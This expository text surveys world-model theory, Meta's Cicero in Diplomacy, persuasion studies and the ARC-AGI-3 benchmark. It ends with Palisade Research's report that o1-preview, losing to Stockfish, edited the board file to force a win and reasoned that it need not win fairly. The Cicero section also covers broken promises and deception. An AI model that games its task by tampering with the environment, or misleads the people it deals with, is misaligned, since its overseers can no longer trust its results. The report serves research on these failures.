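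Oddly, success at these goals requires the agent to contain the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals describe the true state of the world, not what the agent sees. They also have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random until it happens to have made all 25 attempts. It needs knowledge only for the opening bet, and it may reach the goal without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for slowness, and that it can fail when goals concern only observations. For example, an agent whose goal is to make a fuel gauge read "full" has to know how the gauge behaves, but perhaps not how much fuel is in the tank.

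Nayebi defines success by what an agent can observe, and reaches a more modest conclusion. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation, and needs to do well only on average. To do so, it must remember whatever parts of the past affect its bets. Suppose two landlords are silent today, but last week one promised to pay for a boiler and the other refused. An agent that can't tell them apart will make the same bet about both, and will probably lose one of the bets.

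However, even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. To tell which it is, an examiner can offer a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until the agent switches. Nayebi's version seems closer to the tenant's situation, because a tenant can check whether a letter has arrived, but nobody can score an agent on a landlord's private intentions.

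### What counts as a world model

How far the theorem contradicts Brooks depends on what counts as a world model. He denied that agents need explicit representations, and the theorem doesn't require any. An agent could satisfy the premise by looking up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every situation and goal. An examiner could still calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices, even though nothing in the agent predicts or plans.

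Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about the earlier causal theorem, which doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. In practice no lookup table could be large enough to hold all the agent's answers, and a system that has to compress them probably needs something more like a working model. But that argument is about memory and training, and isn't part of the theorem. Researchers such as LeCun, who want to build world models into agents deliberately, also need this argument.

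Other researchers look for the model inside the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says a network has a world model only if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. The network doesn't have to predict the results of actions, and perfect performance on a task isn't enough to prove that it has one. The two definitions can therefore disagree. A network that keeps track of a chessboard but can't predict the effect of a move would pass this test and fail Richens's, while the agent with the enormous table would pass only Richens's.

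*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term "world model" to compressed models of how the physical world changes, which should handle every kind of sensory data. MuZero's model of Go wouldn't qualify. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Under this definition, some of the agents Brooks had in mind might have world models too, and much of the dispute would be about what the term means.

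Researchers also disagree about what makes a model good. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts models that mirror reality with models that guide action. On the second view, a bat and a bee can have different models of the same garden without either being more correct, because they need to do different things there. The theorem partly fits each view. The probabilities it recovers are those of the real environment, but the agent has to get them right only where its goals depend on them.

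A world model, under any of these definitions, is not the same as understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that a system could represent states and predict how they change without having what philosophers call understanding. The maintenance robot, for example, could know that the restart button works three times in ten, and choose its actions accordingly, without knowing why the machine jams.

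## Cicero, which joined negotiation to planning in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy spend much of their time talking because they need each other's help, whereas chess and Go players gain nothing by talking to their opponents. In 2022 the technology company Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it negotiated with people in ordinary English and did better than most of them. To do this, it had to combine negotiation with planning.

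Each of Diplomacy's seven players runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of them. On each turn, the players first negotiate privately in pairs, then simultaneously reveal the orders for their armies and fleets. A unit normally can't push out another without support from a second unit, which may belong to a different player. Much of the negotiation is about this support, and players are free to break their promises to provide it.

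A player needs to find good moves and persuade others to help with them. Since only one player can win outright, alliances tend to break down, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) points out that a deception works only if the victim doesn't notice it in time. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight kinds of negotiating tactic in games between humans. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, with the strongest being 0.24 for discussing moves and 0.20 for building rapport. They don't show that talking caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more to talk about.

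### How Cicero plays a turn

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, gives an example in which Cicero plays Italy. Austria proposes an alliance and asks for Italy's support in moving an army into Bohemia. Cicero handles the proposal and the request in four steps.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A model trained on human games estimates each player's likely orders from the board and the messages, and a planning algorithm adjusts those estimates towards moves that would benefit that player.

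Second, Cicero chooses a pair of plans, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent. One is the set of orders it currently plans to give. The other is a set of orders for Austria, the best for Italy among those Austria is reasonably likely to accept. Here Cicero plans to support Austria into Bohemia, and the orders for Austria include supporting Italy into Bulgaria.

Third, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message: "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

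Fourth, a series of filters checks the message. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in a small test they caught 83% of it. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intent, and one more removes those that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by warning a neighbour of an attack.

Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays its latest plan.

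The language model had to learn how messages relate to plans. Its training data included about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, but the records showed only what players wrote and what they finally did, which could differ because some players had lied or changed their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on exchanges that seemed truthful, and used it to label each message with an estimate of what the two players would have done if the conversation had ended there. In a test on 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of the resulting model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw neither the board nor the plan.

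### Predicting people who may not keep their word

Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet. Cicero has no lie detector to apply to the promise during play. Instead, it weighs what people usually do after such a conversation against what England would gain by doing something else. The planning algorithm gives each action $a$ a probability according to the rule

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

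Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would take action $a$ after those messages, $Q(a)$ is the player's expected gain from that action, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $\tau(a)$ gets.

Suppose people withdraw with probability 0.8 and attack with probability 0.2, and that withdrawing gains a player 0 and attacking gains 1. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights for withdrawing and attacking are $0.8$ and $0.2e^{2} \approx 1.48$, so the probability of an attack is $1.48/2.28 \approx 0.65$. If $\lambda = 2$, the weight for attacking drops to $0.2e^{0.5} \approx 0.33$ and the probability to about 0.29. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more the player does what people usually do instead of acting on the expected gain.

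England's gain from attacking also depends on what the other players do, and their gains depend on what England does. The algorithm therefore applies the rule to the players, recalculates the gains from the new probabilities, and averages the results over many rounds.

Cicero chooses its own orders with a different formula, taking the action with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$, where $\lambda$ is only 0.003. With the numbers above, attacking scores about 0.995 and withdrawing about $-0.001$, so Cicero would attack. Habit would change this choice only if the two gains differed by less than about 0.004.

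In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls its own forces back. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England instead demands that Cicero's armies leave two coastal territories, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Messages can thus change both Cicero's predictions and its moves, but Cicero does not treat every message as true.

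Cicero also tracks what each player knows. When it plans an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's moves assuming the victim hasn't seen the allies' messages. KataGo's search, by contrast, assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does.

### Why self-play alone fails with human partners

AlphaZero needed no human games because it could learn by playing itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play algorithms approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold when players can help each other. For example, a program that learned to drive only among copies of itself might learn to keep left, which would prevent collisions with the copies but be dangerous on a road where people keep right.

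In earlier research, programs that learned to negotiate with each other succeeded at their task using messages that people couldn't interpret. Even in Diplomacy without messages, an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several humans, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect.

Bakhtin and colleagues still used self-play to teach Cicero which positions were valuable, but a version of the planning rule kept its play close to that of humans throughout. They left conversations out of this training because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Instead they relied on the moves in human games, which already reflected whatever the players had agreed. This limits how far self-play's success in board games can extend to social skills. An agent could learn these skills from experience, but some of that experience has to involve people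 or records of their behavior.

### Cicero's results against people

Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, had expected in 2019 that success would take a decade.

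The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but players didn't know that Cicero was in their games. One player mentioned a suspicion after a game, but nobody identified Cicero. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, which probably helped Cicero go unnoticed, since people in a hurry also send messages that don't quite make sense.

The league results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. To separate negotiation from planning, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied what some copies could send. The best kind of communication gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more. But copies of Cicero already predict one another fairly well, so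 these games don't show how much negotiation helps in games among people.

Copies of Cicero then played 24 games with humans, who knew that at least one opponent was a computer. Cicero won 20, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The comparison between players of the same power is more convincing. Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres as Austria and humans 1.0, although the two were almost level as Italy.

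To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating. They counted an attempt as successful if a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero was evidently much better at tactics than at persuasion. Some of the gap may come from prejudice, since players learned to recognise the program during a game and may have discounted its messages. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody knew it was a program.

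### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, and Meta advertised the program's "honesty as a tactic". Wongkamjan and colleagues quote The Washington Post calling it "adept at negotiation and trickery".

The design partly supports both descriptions. Cicero based its messages on the moves it intended to make at the time, so its designers gave it no way to plan a false promise. But one filter blocked messages that would reveal a harmful plan, so a neighbour could receive friendly messages and no warning. Cicero could also make a promise, then find a better move and play it without telling anyone. Its promises affected its choice of moves only through the habit term, which had very little weight because $\lambda$ was tiny.

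Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of the messages that humans sent each other. Only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, the human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, but only 7.1% of those from other humans. They also admitted to lying more than twice as often to Cicero (273 lies in about 5,150 messages) as to each other (45 in about 2,280).

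Whether Cicero deceived people depends on what counts as deception. If deception requires a plan to create a false belief, Cicero's design made it unlikely, and a count of broken promises can't show that it happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes changing a plan without telling a partner who relies on it. By that definition, Cicero deceived people, but apparently less often than people deceived one another.

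### An interface built for one game

Cicero used messages to revise its plans and used its plans to decide what messages to send. None of the earlier game-playing programs in this comparison did anything similar. But this worked only because Cicero's designers had decided what would pass between the negotiation and planning parts, namely a list of Diplomacy orders for the sender and the recipient.

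Cicero couldn't plan anything that didn't fit on that list. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding the tone of a message or the moves of third parties, but these would have been harder to label in the training data and for the planner to choose. The language model could still write an apology, because people in its training games had apologised, but the planner couldn't decide that an apology was needed. It also couldn't choose to ask a question to learn the answer, or to give away a secret to gain trust. It judged conversation only by its effect on the current turn, so it didn't consider how a broken promise might damage a relationship years later in the game.

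A tenant who learns halfway through a phone call that the landlord is worried about insurance can change the plan accordingly. Cicero could do this only if its designers had already added insurance to the interface. It models other people unusually well for a game-playing program and carries out plans that combine two domains, but it can't learn a third domain or work out a new connection between the two it has.

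General language models don't need a connection between negotiation and planning like Cicero's, because the same model reads the messages, writes the replies and chooses the orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets such models play the full game without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, with scores that rewarded survival, supply centres and early victory. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and the weakest model averaged 29.4.

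The models still had plenty of help. The harness described the board in text, listed every legal move and worked out the nearest enemies and the routes to them. It also gave each model a private diary and a rating of every rival from enemy to ally. Even so, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The researchers also raised a small model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten by rewriting the basic prompt to demand aggressive play. So people were still supplying some of the skill, although nobody had specified which kinds of message should go with which orders.

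The four models that Duffy and colleagues checked broke, on average, between 35% and 51% of their promises. Cicero's rate was a share of all its messages, not just its promises, so these figures don't show that the models were less honest. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals. The models broke about two-thirds to three-quarters of their promises to support another player's unit, but they also often got support orders wrong.

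One result suggests that negotiation did influence the models' moves. With messages, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than its closest rival, Kimi-K2, but without messages its lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. The models never played against humans or Cicero, so the scores can't show whether they had become as good as Cicero. The models are also now more than a year old.

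### Persuasion outside games

Cicero's weakness at persuasion doesn't seem to be a general limit on AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared language models with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for ordinary members of the public, whose best performers got £10.

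| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. It still beat them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across groups the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the amount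 of information the AI provides, which fits the evidence better than any special insight into people.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

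When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. Neither had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These conversations were also easier than Diplomacy in some ways. The participants had at most £1 at stake and no reason to see the other side as a rival, whereas a Diplomacy player who agrees to the wrong proposal may lose the game. The researchers chose the goal and told the AI what kind of argument to use, so it didn't have to work out whom to persuade or why. An agent running a business would have to work that out itself, and would deal with the same suppliers and staff again.

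It would also need its claims to be true. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A tenant's agent might win the landlord's consent just as easily by quoting the wrong price, but the plan would fail when the fitter sent the bill.

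## ARC-AGI-3, games whose rules the agent must discover

Cicero's designers gave it the rules of Diplomacy, a format for its orders and thousands of human games to learn from. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games that come without instructions. On the start screen of a preview game, ARC Prize tells players only that they have to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing.

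The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as solid objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A language model also gets a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, with instructions on how to reply.

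MuZero also had to learn how its games worked, but it could play each one for years and learn from a score. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the first time the player encounters a game.

### The first level of ls20

ARC Prize gives its games meaningless names so that the names contain no hints. In *ls20*, one of the public games, the player first sees a blue and orange square on a floor of square tiles. A black box directly above the square encloses a small blue shape, and a white and grey plus is elsewhere on the floor. The edge of the screen shows a larger copy of the blue shape in a different orientation, a yellow bar and three small red squares.

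A sensible first test is to press an arrow key and see what changes. When an agent built by the independent researcher Banwait (2026) in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* pressed "up", a blue and orange square moved up one tile and a yellow bar got shorter. This suggested that the player controls the square and that the number of moves is limited.

The two blue shapes differ only in size and orientation, so perhaps the player has to make them match. The plus has no obvious purpose yet, so it is worth stepping on. Doing so changes the shape at the edge of the screen. Once the two shapes match, the player can enter the box and finish the level. In the full game, the player must match colour and shape as well as rotation before running out of energy, according to jyesawtellrickson's *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a blog post on an early version.

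A player who knows all this can plan backwards from the box to the matching shape, then to the plus, and then to a route across the floor. The difficulty is first working out that the box is the goal. Random key presses win this level about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize accepts those odds in opening levels, which serve as tutorials, but aimed to keep them below one in 10,000 elsewhere.

### How actions become a score

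If people typically complete level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

The score is the square of the number of actions people take divided by the number the agent takes, counting only actions in the game and not thinking. If people take 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human action count to save money. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum score of 115%, as does the formula in *Schema* (2026), but the formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, which would allow 132%.

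Level $l$ has weight $l$, so later levels count for more. Agents with very different abilities can get similar scores. In ls20, whose seven levels have a total weight of 28, an agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores $6/28$, or 21%. An agent that completes all seven but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

Counting actions matters because agents can otherwise make a lot of progress by brute force. A preview competition in 2025 ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in each game. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels by learning to predict which actions would change the picture and trying those.

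The human figure $h_l$ comes from tests on members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level, but one lucky run could then set the standard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize also describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Six of 13 testers completed ls20, and only two of 14 completed another game, bp35. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above the average person's.

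### From half a percent to nearly everything

ARC Prize uses 55 unpublished games for its official tests of leading models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

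ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The models usually noticed what an action did but couldn't turn it into a rule they could use. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never realised that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. Winning a level doesn't prove that a model has understood it. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then took the same mistake into the second level and got stuck.

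Opus 5 was the first model to do much better. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize tested it at only one level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, because time was short. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the previous record as 7.8% and reports that Opus 5 sometimes translated a game into algebra, for example by writing equations for reflections.

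ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra took this further by keeping notes in a compact code of its own, with entries for the positions of objects, the state of each mechanism and the order of planned moves. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

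### What the two harnesses supply

The Standard harness carries forward any notes a model writes in its replies but discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between actions. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version so that the model can continue. Neither harness supplies rules or strategies for the games.

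OpenAI had argued for both features in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again on every turn and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. When they retained its reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

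François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but not to general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, and asks testers to report settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It keeps the Standard harness because that harness tests every model under the same conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future human-level AI should be able to handle.

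Astra's results show how much the choice matters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That criticism is fair, but the headline goes too far. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Astra's near-perfect score therefore depended on a much better model as well as better memory.

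*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), which included Astra's public runs in a comparison of people and models, provides some evidence that memory was the problem. Astra finished 12 of the 25 public games on the Standard harness and all 25 on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, it later lost or distorted its understanding of 55 of the 221 game rules it had recognised, compared with four of 132 on the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter figure may be too low, because those records reveal less of the model's thinking. The difference in the bottom row of the table is puzzling because, with reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or some other feature of the adapter presumably accounts for it.

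People remember their own thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether a system can learn a new game. The learning still comes from the model, because the harness only preserves what the model produced. When people put their own solutions into a harness, the score no longer reflects only the model's learning. ARC Prize describes a Duke University harness, designed around three public games, that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

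Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that a harness can help without doing either of these things. His agent is built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty. A simple script then reminded it of its goal and told it to continue, without giving advice about the game. Its average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and reasoning effort. An agent designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better, but having the script restart lost games closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The agent could already restart games itself but didn't always use this ability well. The changes also increased computation, which may explain part of the gain.

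### Seeing, discovering and planning

Banwait argues that models struggle with these games mainly because they can't see them properly. A harness can send the grid as 4,096 numbers, which makes walls and corridors hard to recognise. In October 2026 he gave the first level of ls20 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in several forms. With the numbers alone, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24, and with a picture, a description and the ability to run code, it needed six. He ran each version only once. The six-action result is also doubtful, because in his own software the player starts six steps from the plus, which leaves no actions for reaching the box.

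Banwait then gave the model a harder level with a full explanation of what each object was and did. It won in six actions, after failing with screenshots alone. He concludes that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the game. But the explanation contained what ARC-AGI-3 players must discover, so the result shows that discovery was hard, however well the model could see. *DiG-bench* (2026) supports this reading with text-based games, where vision hardly matters. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat seven of eight levels with the rules and two without them.

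Banwait's own software also shows the limits of studying the screen without acting. Nobody can tell from a picture, for example, that a plus changes a shape somewhere else on the screen. The software measures distances and identifies matching shapes exactly, then guesses what each object is for and suggests an action to check the guess. On games he hadn't used to develop it, the guesses were right between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess.

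His full agent runs on a single graphics processor and uses a model that anyone can download. In the benchmark's official competition, which uses hidden games and allows nine hours for all of them, it scored 16.53, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first stage. This was a large improvement, but the score suggests that systems with little computing power don't yet have Astra's ability.

### How people learn the games

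Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing the public games and analysed 144 successful runs by 64 players. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. People made an analogy with something outside the game in 26% of their runs, and successful models did so in 22%. Since people make such analogies too, GPT-5.5's mistake about Breakout was to keep acting on a bad one.

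People were more willing to try something without a theory. Such attempts made up 41% of the actions they took to gather information, compared with 11% for the models, although Liu and colleagues put another 35% of the models' actions in a mixed category. People also used vaguer descriptions. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lure it along a detour, without working out how far behind it moved. A model, by contrast, recorded an enemy's exact positions and the number of moves in its patrol.

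People and models both revised most of the false beliefs that the researchers identified, 11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models. The totals don't show that models are wrong more often, because models write down many more of their beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and people checked samples. The researchers chose successful runs, so the study is more informative about how players succeed than about why they fail.

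### Language models playing Pokémon

Language models have also finished much longer games. In Pokémon FireRed, a player explores a large region, catches and trains creatures, and fights many battles. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the game with a harness that supplied only vision. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* relays a similar claim by Anthropic about its model Fable 5, which worked from screenshots. Anthropic also notes that Fable 5 still couldn't complete every ARC-AGI-3 game.

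A model can finish FireRed, which takes people many hours, yet fail at puzzles that successful testers typically completed in about eight minutes. OpenAI blames the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, and its experiment with Sol shows that the harness was part of the reason. Familiarity probably matters too. FireRed dates from 2004, and a model's training text likely includes many guides to it, whereas ARC Prize designed its games to be unlike existing ones. Finishing FireRed is therefore better evidence that a model can pursue a goal over a long time than that it can learn an unknown domain.

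OpenAI also mentions Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. Sol beat a randomised challenge in the game, so it can't have memorised the answer. But the game is a sequel, so knowledge of the original would help.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, ran Opus 5 in its general-purpose harness and reports a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. This was presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize doesn't release the others for outside testing. The result suggests that Opus 5 could do much more than its official score of 30.16% implied, but ARC Prize hasn't verified the result and doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress.

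### A world with a restart button

Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI system can learn small domains that nobody built into it, predict what its actions will do there and plan with those predictions. The main doubt is whether it was trained on similar games. A company could generate thousands of them, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it, because Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours in an ARC puzzle without being told which was which. To reduce this risk, the foundation made the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately different from the public ones. It reports no similar sign for Astra.

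The games still provide much of the help that chess gives AlphaZero. The player has a short list of controls, learns at once when a level is complete and can restart after a mistake, which uses up actions but undoes all the damage. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and no other person is involved. A tenant with a broken boiler also has to discover how an unfamiliar landlord will react, but can't restart the conversation after offending him. Liu and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include hidden information, chance and delayed effects, which would make learning from experience harder.

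ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim it shows human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". This was true only on the Provider Adapter harness, which the quotation doesn't mention. Matching people on the benchmark is also a much narrower claim than matching them in general.

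ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote four programs, one each to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox, the restricted environment where its code ran. A system that can run programs might try this to find a way to win outside the game.

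## Models that won at chess by changing the board file

Arbital's writers noted that a player can also win a real chess game by distracting the opponent, bribing someone or switching the pieces. In early 2025, researchers reported that two language models had tried to win by changing the board file, which is much like switching the pieces.

### A game the models couldn't win

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. TIME, which saw the results before publication, calls the task seemingly impossible, since none of the models played nearly as well as Stockfish. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line. A command line lets its user control a computer by typing instructions, so it can be used for much more than entering chess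 moves. Each model also had a scratchpad, where it could write out its reasoning for the researchers to read.

In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview was losing to the chess engine Stockfish. It wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that recorded where each piece stood, which gave it a winning position and made Stockfish resign. Morris reports that models also overwrote parts of the game's software or used Stockfish to choose their own moves.

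Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models never tried without a hint from the researchers, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the hint as telling them that normal play wouldn't succeed.

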